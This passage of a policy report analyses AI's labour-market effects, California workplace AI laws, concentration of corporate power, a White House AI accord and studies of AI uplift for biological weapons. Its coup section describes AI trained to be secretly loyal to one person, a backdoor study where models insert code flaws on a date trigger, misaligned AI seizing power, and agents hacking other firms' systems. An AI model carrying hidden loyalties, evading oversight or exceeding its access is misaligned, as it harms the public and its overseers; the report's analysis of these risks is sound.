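Comparing more and less exposed groups also cannot detect the harm Korinek worries about most, which is AI replacing workers across all occupations. If AI reduced employment by the same proportion in every occupation, both groups would shrink equally and the gap would be zero. General substitution would show up in total employment, which rose by about 6% at the firms in the sample. These data therefore show no overall job losses from AI so far, but that is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

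### How remote work can imitate AI

The gap between exposed and less exposed jobs measures AI's effect only if nothing else affected the two groups differently, and remote work may have. New employees who rarely sit near experienced colleagues learn more slowly and are harder to supervise, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has no effect. Young people's employment would have grown by 10% in all jobs, but in jobs that can be done from home, remote work makes it 20% lower than it would otherwise have been. People can do 80% of the exposed jobs from home, but only 20% of the less exposed ones.

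| Young workers (invented numbers) | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs, remote | 800 | 704 |
| Exposed jobs, on site | 200 | 220 |
| Less exposed jobs, remote | 200 | 176 |
| Less exposed jobs, on site | 800 | 880 |

Employment fell by 12% in remote jobs and grew by 10% in on-site jobs, for exposed and less exposed jobs alike. Exposed jobs now employ 924 people and less exposed jobs 1,056, so a researcher who compared only these totals would report a shortfall of 12.5% and might blame AI for it. Comparing remote jobs with remote jobs and on-site jobs with on-site jobs corrects this mistake, because if AI had been the cause, exposed jobs would have fallen behind in both comparisons.

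Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, made this correction using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Their rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Acemoglu and Restrepo could isolate the effect of robots more easily, because the places most exposed to robots were mostly different from those most exposed to imports, offshoring or other kinds of computer equipment.

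When Lambert and Schindler looked at AI exposure alone, a typical increase (one standard deviation) predicted a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they also accounted for remote work, the fall predicted by AI exposure shrank to 0.41 points. The fall predicted by remote work shrank less, from 1.69 points to 1.42. They also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted away from junior staff more than similar firms did. They could not run the same test for AI because they had no equivalent record of which firms had adopted it.

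Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work in their payroll data, but got a different result from Lambert and Schindler. Before the adjustment, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 points behind the least exposed fifth. The adjustment reduced the gap only to about 15 points. Among occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, the more exposed ones also did worse. When the researchers followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and seniority ratings based partly on job titles.

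Remote work also doesn't easily explain why the decline for young workers in the payroll data was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and did not appear consistently where they mostly use it as an aid. The effect of a shift to working from home should not depend on how people use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online labour platform where freelance writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Those writers presumably worked remotely already, so a shift to remote work can't account for the drop.

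But there are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole 19% gap. The difference between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 points to 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. They suggest that something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge graduates bring to a first job. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also only about 2 points in a large national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll sample, although the two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services. The researchers call their findings descriptive, not causal.

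Timing is also disputed. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, argues that the junior share of hiring was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI cannot have caused that part of the decline. In the payroll data, however, occupations exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic and by that month had only returned to their earlier relative position. If the decline were just a return to normal, it should have stopped there, but their young workforce fell a further 17 or 18 points behind.

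Studies of recent graduates mostly cast doubt on AI as the cause. Employ America notes that graduates' advantage in the job market had been shrinking since the 2010s. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis that found AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers and pointed to remote work instead. These findings count against AI as the main cause of graduates' difficulties, but AI could still have a smaller effect on particular jobs. For example, a weak labour market could hurt everyone while AI makes things worse for junior programmers.

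Taken together, the evidence suggests that AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, by an amount that could be well below 19%.

### When a remedy has to know the cause

Officials can decide unemployment insurance claims without settling this dispute. In the United States, the insurance pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own, whether the employer bought a robot, lost customers to a foreign competitor or started using a chatbot.

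Trade Adjustment Assistance shows what happens when a programme requires workers to prove why they lost their jobs. Congress created it in 1962 to help Americans who lost their jobs because of trade. Singling them out was sensible because the government had chosen to lower tariffs and wanted to compensate the people harmed. But workers had to show that imports resulting from those tariff cuts were the major cause of their layoffs, and officials approved no petition until 1969. In 1974, Congress relaxed the test so that imports only had to have "contributed importantly". Workers still had to file a petition as a group, and the Labor Department had to investigate why their employer had cut jobs. Those who qualified could get retraining and longer income support, but workers who lost similar jobs to robots could not. The department's authority to approve new petitions lapsed in 2022.

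An AI version of this programme would be harder to run. Investigators of trade cases could ask a company's customers whether they had switched to imports. But the payroll data suggest that AI harms young people mainly by keeping them from being hired, and someone who was never hired has no employer or layoff to investigate. Two teams of economists with millions of records disagree about how much of the decline AI caused, so a claims officer would struggle to judge whether AI was the reason one applicant wasn't hired.

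Unemployment insurance also misses new graduates, because applicants need a recent history of earnings. A subsidy for employers who hire and train beginners would reach these graduates, whether AI or remote work had kept them out of jobs. Tawil recommends trials of practical training and of wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Both would be useful under most of the forecasts he reviews.

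The cause of job losses matters more when a government wants to address that cause. If remote work is largely responsible, a tax on AI would not solve the problem, but firms can bring new staff into the office or learn to supervise them better at a distance. Lambert and Schindler regard their result as good news for this reason, and say that AI would call for more dramatic remedies. If AI is going to replace workers in nearly all jobs, retraining will fail too, because it assumes that there is other work to train for. Korinek and colleagues think that how people receive an income might then have to change. A halt to training stronger models would limit how general AI becomes but, as with propaganda, would leave existing models in use.

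California has just made a modest attempt to record the causes of layoffs. Large employers already have to give notice of mass layoffs. From January 2027, they must also disclose in the notice when AI or other automation was wholly or substantially the cause, and which tasks the technology will take over, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. A mistake matters much less here than under Trade Adjustment Assistance, because nobody's benefits depend on the answer. The notices should give researchers better data on layoffs, but they won't cover junior jobs that companies stop advertising.

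### California's ban on dismissals by AI alone

California also passed a law about a much narrower harm, in which an employer dismisses someone because of a computer's mistake that no person checked. The law, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, it forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, and the employer must tell the employee in writing that it used the system.

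The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer finds from the file that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the software's result as grounds for dismissal. The steps leading to the harm are clear, and the law interrupts them before the mistake leads to someone losing their job.

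Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader version a year earlier, which also covered decisions such as hiring, promotion and job assignments. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reported his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools." He wanted a bill that addressed the specific ways employers misuse the technology. The version he signed in September 2026 comes much closer to that. But it still covers scores from ordinary statistical models as well as AI, and it does not define "primarily".

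It is less clear whether the law needs to single out software. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so a manager who may not act on an unchecked software score may still act on an unchecked hunch. A technology-neutral law would require employers to verify the facts before any dismissal for misconduct. That would protect more workers, but it would also change employment law far more than legislators worried about AI intended. The argument for the narrower rule is that software can apply the same mistake to thousands of employees at once. The narrower rule does not protect anyone whose employer decides, after careful human review, that AI can do the job more cheaply.

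## Power in the hands of unelected company leaders

The pause letter objected to leaving decisions about AI to unelected tech leaders. The same kind of complaint applies on a smaller scale when an employer replaces staff with software, since the people affected had no vote on it. Few people would argue that such decisions should be left to unelected leaders. But the unelected leaders of large companies have always made decisions that affect the public.

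### Railways, oil, telephones and social media

In 1883, American railway managers divided the country into time zones so they could print usable timetables. Most towns reset their clocks, and Congress did not write the zones into law until 1918. Railways also strongly influenced which farmers and towns prospered, because they could charge one customer more than another for the same journey. Congress responded in 1887 by requiring railways to publish their rates and keep them reasonable.

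At its height, Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil. In 1911, the Supreme Court upheld an order that split it into 34 companies. AT&T ran most of the telephone system until 1984, when a settlement with the government split off its local telephone companies. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him on what billions of people may post. The US government tried to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 a federal judge found that the company did not hold a monopoly.

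People who complain about unelected company leaders may mean that too few companies make the decisions, or that those companies don't answer to the people affected. Competition law helps when there are too few companies, but it does much less to make them accountable. The break-up of Standard Oil, for example, created 34 companies, each run by an unelected board. Corporate governance, the rules by which directors and shareholders supervise managers, makes managers answer to a company's owners but not to the public. Where the public needed protection, as with railway rates, legislators wrote rules for the industry.

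As stated in the letter, then, the worry is generic. It fits AI less well than oil in one respect, because several companies are competing to build the strongest models, and this race was itself a complaint in the letter. Justifying rules aimed at AI requires showing that AI gives company leaders a power that railway and oil magnates lacked, or removes a check that they faced.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

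Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove such a check. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explains that people staging a coup without AI need soldiers to move, officials to keep the government running and many others to stand aside, and any of them can refuse. The hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991 failed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building.

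A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each person has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance that somebody exposes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With five people, it is about 5%. If AI systems did the work of the other 95, the plot would be much more likely to stay secret.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned about AI that outperforms human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as planning, cyberattacks and weapons design. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to him. The model might behave normally while governments and armies adopt it, and pass the loyalty on to later models it helps to build. If AI speeds up AI research, one project could also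 get far ahead of the rest, and the few people who control it could use capabilities that nobody else has.

The historical part of this argument is sound, because refusals have stopped coups. Refusals have also limited what those in charge of AI companies can do. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. The employees supported their leader in that case, but the threat worked because the company needed them. If AI did their research, they would have much less leverage, whichever side they were on.

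There is some experimental evidence on hidden loyalties. In a 2024 Anthropic study, researchers trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model that does this is still far from one that promotes one person's interests through a complicated plot while auditors search for signs of it. The claims that AI will be able to run an army or a ministry, or that one company will get far enough ahead to overpower a state, are also forecasts.

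A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter could not easily use people to control it. AI companies have already had trouble controlling their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Unreliable AI might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and cause a different disaster.

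Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state and military officers as well as company leaders, so their argument depends little on whether a leader is elected. An elected president who already commands an army may be better placed to misuse AI than a chief executive. Moving control of AI from companies to a government would therefore address the letter's complaint about unelected leaders, but it would leave the danger of misuse in place and could increase it.

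### When institutions stop needing people

Ordinary people might also lose power without any plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people's work, so they cannot neglect people too badly. For governments, the argument has four steps:

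1. Governments need citizens' labour, taxes and military service, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and allow them some say.
2. AI takes over most of the work, and its profits replace wages as the main source of tax.
3. AI also takes over much of policing, surveillance and fighting, so governments rely less on people who might refuse orders, and can stop protests before they grow.
4. Governments can then ignore citizens at little cost, even if elections continue.

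Only the first step describes something people have observed. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens take less part in politics. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. The claim that AI will end employers' and governments' need for people depends on how general AI is, which economists dispute in the debate about jobs.

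One reply is that institutions can correct one another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them, so it could stop the payments whenever it chose. Companies that had grown rich on AI could also lobby against the tax, as tobacco companies used their money to influence laws and public attitudes.

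Norway, a good test of the rentier comparison, was already a democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners in most rich countries also keep their votes and incomes, although few of them work. These cases suggest that established rights can outlast the need for people's labour. They are not decisive, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, people still staff the police and the army, and nobody has observed a state that needs almost no human labour.

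*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they rely on uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while people still do much of the work, people would lose only some of their bargaining power.

Company leaders might lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose business to firms that let AI decide, until even the people nominally in charge control very little. Electing those people would not help much. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They suggest measuring the problem first, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

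### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

Competition law would help with one part of the coup argument. If regulators stopped a leading AI company from buying its rivals, or broke it up, it would be harder for one group to get far ahead. This would not expose a hidden loyalty, and it could make gradual disempowerment worse, because competition pushes firms to replace people.

Competition law can also discourage companies from agreeing to be careful. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A judge in such a case may have to decide whether the companies were protecting the public or their profits, even though an agreement to slow down could do both.

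Another way to spread power is to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer then cannot cut off a customer or keep the model's abilities to itself, and outsiders can check the model for hidden behaviour. But the developer also cannot withdraw the model or stop criminals from removing its safeguards. A company with enormous data centres also keeps an advantage over people who download the model, because it can run far more copies.

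Wider access to a powerful model reduces the concentration of power but also weakens control over misuse. Someone who fears company leaders may want the model released, while someone who fears terrorists may want the company to keep it private. The complaint about unelected leaders doesn't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't include who would do what with the model. A compromise is to give rival companies, public bodies and independent researchers supervised access without publishing the model's parameters. That would make it harder for one group to keep a capability to itself, though somebody would still have to decide who gets access.

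Outside evaluators working inside the companies would more directly address the features that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed such evaluators in a September 2026 essay, which this report discusses with the other calls for a slowdown. The evaluators could test models for hidden loyalties and check who can use the strongest models internally and with which safeguards switched off. To restrain a company's leaders, however, they would need access that the leaders cannot revoke and the right to report their findings to someone outside the company.

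### The White House accord

The US government has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times reported. Each signatory agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

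- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

No court can enforce these promises as they stand. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might still break existing laws against deceiving customers or investors, which apply to any industry.

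The accord also leaves the choice of auditor open. It creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is reasonable because a company that picks and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one.

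The accord's larger gap is that it does little to limit the leaders themselves. Companies promise controls to ensure that "their technology behaves as intended," according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A model that secretly served the chief executive would behave as he intended. Auditors might discover this while checking the model's alignment, but nothing in the four layers requires them to look for it. The accord is better suited to the danger of AI agents accidentally hacking other companies.

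Anyone can read the accord, but not the US government's rules for frontier models. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine such models before release. After a White House meeting with the largest AI companies in August, the administration kept the rules private, and smaller laboratories objected, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the public must be able to oversee the government's review, and that Congress needed the full framework to write laws. Under private rules, the largest companies can answer to officials without either group answering to voters.

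Officials have since added some deadlines. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date.

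The board committee is the only layer with authority over a chief executive, and recent events at Nvidia raise doubts about how independent it can be. Jensen Huang, who signed the accord for Nvidia, resigned as chief executive on November 12 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. He had admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors, so the pressure to take him back came from an elected leader.

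## Biological weapons: what AI adds to an internet search

People tried to make biological weapons long before chatbots existed. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried and failed to make them in the early 1990s. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, US intelligence agencies concluded in 2026 that several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon is generic when stated that simply, because a university library could help too.

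Since 2023, researchers have made this fear measurable by asking how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with AI than without it. They call this ratio uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, and an uplift of 2 means it doubles the chance of success.

### The missing comparison group

Early studies tested whether language models would give out dangerous biological information, and found that they would. In 2023, for example, Gopal and colleagues showed that an open-weight model could produce accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Critics replied that this information was already online, and that the studies could not show that the models added any risk because they had no comparison group using only the internet.

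Two studies from early 2024, one by the research institute RAND and one by OpenAI, tested what a language model adds to an internet search. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither study found a significant increase in access to the information an attack would require. The paper adds that information might not be the main obstacle. Someone can read exactly what a skilled laboratory worker does and still be unable to do it.

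### A six-step test for added risk

Kapoor, who had also criticised the pause letter, and his colleagues proposed a framework for judging whether a model adds to a risk. They designed it for open-weight models and adapted it from the way computer security specialists describe attacks, but most of it applies equally well to models that a company keeps under its own control. An analyst has to:

1. identify the threat, including who would cause the harm, how, and with what resources;
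2. describe the existing risk without the model;
3. describe the existing defences, such as laws and technical safeguards;
4. give evidence of the marginal risk, given those defences;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, by improving old defences or building new ones;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions in the analysis.

Each step can change the answer for biological weapons. A lone science graduate poses a very different threat from a government laboratory because they start with different skills and equipment. Companies that make DNA to order already screen requests for dangerous sequences, so a model that only told people what to order would add less risk than it seems to.

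Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues lacked four of the six steps. It did not describe the existing risk, give evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, or state its uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it cannot show by itself that open-weight models add to the risk. An incomplete study also can't show that these models add nothing. Kapoor and colleagues' own preliminary findings ranged from a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws to a considerable one for fake sexual images.

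The framework does not settle whether a developer should release a model because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, it does not weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk or account for what society loses if the developer withholds the model. It also cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of yet. It is best suited to known dangers that researchers can test for, and biological weapons fit that description better than most of the concerns in the pause letter.

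### 153 novices in a laboratory

If practical skill is the main obstacle, researchers have to test in a laboratory whether AI helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them an equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

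The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the Internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the Internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users were more successful at four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. AI users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

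Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also measured how far each person got. They tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI therefore seems to have helped people get started and make progress, even though it didn't help more of them finish within eight weeks.

### What a null result can exclude

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that AI made no difference. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the Internet group's, but this figure is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. Its 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of such trials, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

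Hong and colleagues calculated how often a trial with so few successes would detect a real effect. It would find a significant difference only about 36% of the time if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and about 73% of the time if AI tripled them. The trial therefore falls far short of proving that AI gives novices no help.

The trial does count against very large effects. It showed that not every novice with a mid-2025 chatbot could learn this work in a summer. When they planned it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the Internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the Internet group and 27% of the AI group to do so. At the rate the researchers assumed, about 31 of the 77 AI users would have finished, but only four did.

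Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value according to the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. But the researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main test. Overall, the results suggest that AI probably gave novices modest help with individual tasks.

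These figures don't measure how much AI would help in a real attack. The participants had a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. However, they worked only 20 hours a week and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could practise for years. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

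### Better advice from newer models

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing or watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge fully explains the result, better models might not help novices much more.

However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was also to blame. With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one of the three core tasks, which began with choosing materials and a method, a step participants could complete entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as requesting the right materials,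 but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials with a suitable method, and 12 of them succeeded.

Up to 41% of the people who made the right choices at the computer may have succeeded at the hands-on work, far more than we would expect from the overall results. We can't be sure that the others would have done as well with better advice, since the people who chose correctly may have been more capable. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials could find greater uplift.

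Computer-based tests also suggest that AI now helps more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the Internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. The tasks involved no laboratory work, so this figure doesn't show how much AI would help in a laboratory. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tested AI models without human users, the leading models matched or outperformed experts on tasks that combine biology and software, and one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed successfully. If robots do more of the manual work, the need for tacit knowledge will be less of a safeguard.

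Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The best experimental evidence on how much AI helps in practice therefore comes from models more than a year old. The evidence on current models comes mostly from computer tests and from the companies that sell the models.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon.

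Anthropic treats Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1, so it "conservatively" assumes that this one does and adds protections. It made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier threshold (*System card*, 2025).

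Opus 4 was also one of the models available in the novices' trial, which began about a month after its release. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, so it does not rule out significant help, though critics might see it as evidence that Anthropic had been too cautious. Both findings can be correct, because Hong and colleagues asked whether there was good evidence that AI helped, while Anthropic asked whether there was good evidence that it did not.

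The evidence on CB-2 comes largely from small groups of specialists. Experts worked with a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant the model added nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, so the scale includes the baseline that the earliest studies lacked. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading expert.

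Anthropic also had five teams plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell from the plans which teams included a specialist in plant disease. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have done the task at all without the model. The exercise shows that generalists with AI can come close to specialists with AI. But because all five teams had the model, the only evidence of how much it contributed is the participants' own impressions.

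The company based its decision on the model's weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, overstated how well its plans would work, and made mistakes that take considerable expertise to notice. Users who knew how to challenge its answers caught more of those mistakes, which may be why the same model can be more useful to a scientist than to a beginner.

Anthropic has also changed the definition of CB-2. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that to reach the threshold, a model once had to "significantly help" a team and now has to "functionally substitute" for rare expertise. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording ignores other ways a model could help. His objection seems right,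 because Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but still judged it below CB-2. A model that makes a capable team 50% more likely to succeed adds risk even if the team still needs its own expert.

Anthropic's CB-1 decisions are useful evidence that experts take the risk seriously, because the company has an obvious interest in finding its own products safe, and the resulting filters turn away legitimate customers. But the decisions don't measure uplift over a baseline such as an internet search.

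### Attempts, baseline and uplift

Even an exact figure for uplift would not tell us how many more attacks to expect. For that, we also need to know how many people try and how often they would succeed without AI:

added successes = attempts × baseline success rate × (uplift − 1)

The formula follows from the definition of uplift. Without AI, the expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the baseline success rate. AI multiplies that expected number of successes by the uplift. The difference between the two totals is the expected number of successes that AI adds.

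In this table, AI is assumed to make every attacker 1.4 times as likely to succeed. All the numbers are invented, including this uplift, although its size is taken from the estimate for a single laboratory task.

| Who tries | Attempts per decade | Baseline success rate | Added successes per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few novices | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 |
| Many novices | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 |
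| A few trained teams | 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.4 |

AI gives the same uplift in every row, but it adds a thousand times as many successes among the trained teams as among the few novices. Even if AI made the few novices ten times as likely to succeed, it would add only 0.009 successes per decade. This is a reason to worry about small amounts of help for capable groups, which the new wording of CB-2 leaves out.

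A small number of added successes is not necessarily a small risk, because the formula leaves out how much harm each success does. If one successful attack killed a million people, 0.0004 added successes per decade would mean 400 expected deaths per decade. A fraud that AI made slightly easier would not risk harm on that scale. The possibility of such harm from a single attack is the best reason to take precautions before anyone has measured the uplift precisely, though it would apply equally to any other technology that gave attackers the same help.

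The formula also assumes that AI does not change the number of attempts. People who otherwise wouldn't try might do so if they thought a model could guide them. If AI led the trained teams in the table to make 20 attempts instead of 10, the expected number of successes would rise from 1 to 2.8, an increase of 1.8 instead of 0.4.

Nobody knows how many people have tried to use AI to develop biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had banned working scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. It had identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. But CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company saying it could not "assert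 that they intended harm." The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, so the 35 efforts might include several attempts or none. Still, they suggest that the risk is not limited to novices.

### Where a rule could act

For biological weapons, AI probably adds more through advice than through information. A model can respond to one user's particular problem, as an experienced colleague would, while a search engine finds documents written for other readers. Comparing a model's output with what is already online therefore misses part of what AI adds. California's law on frontier models also makes this comparison, by excluding publicly available information. As with propaganda, AI offers something that used to take a trained person's time.

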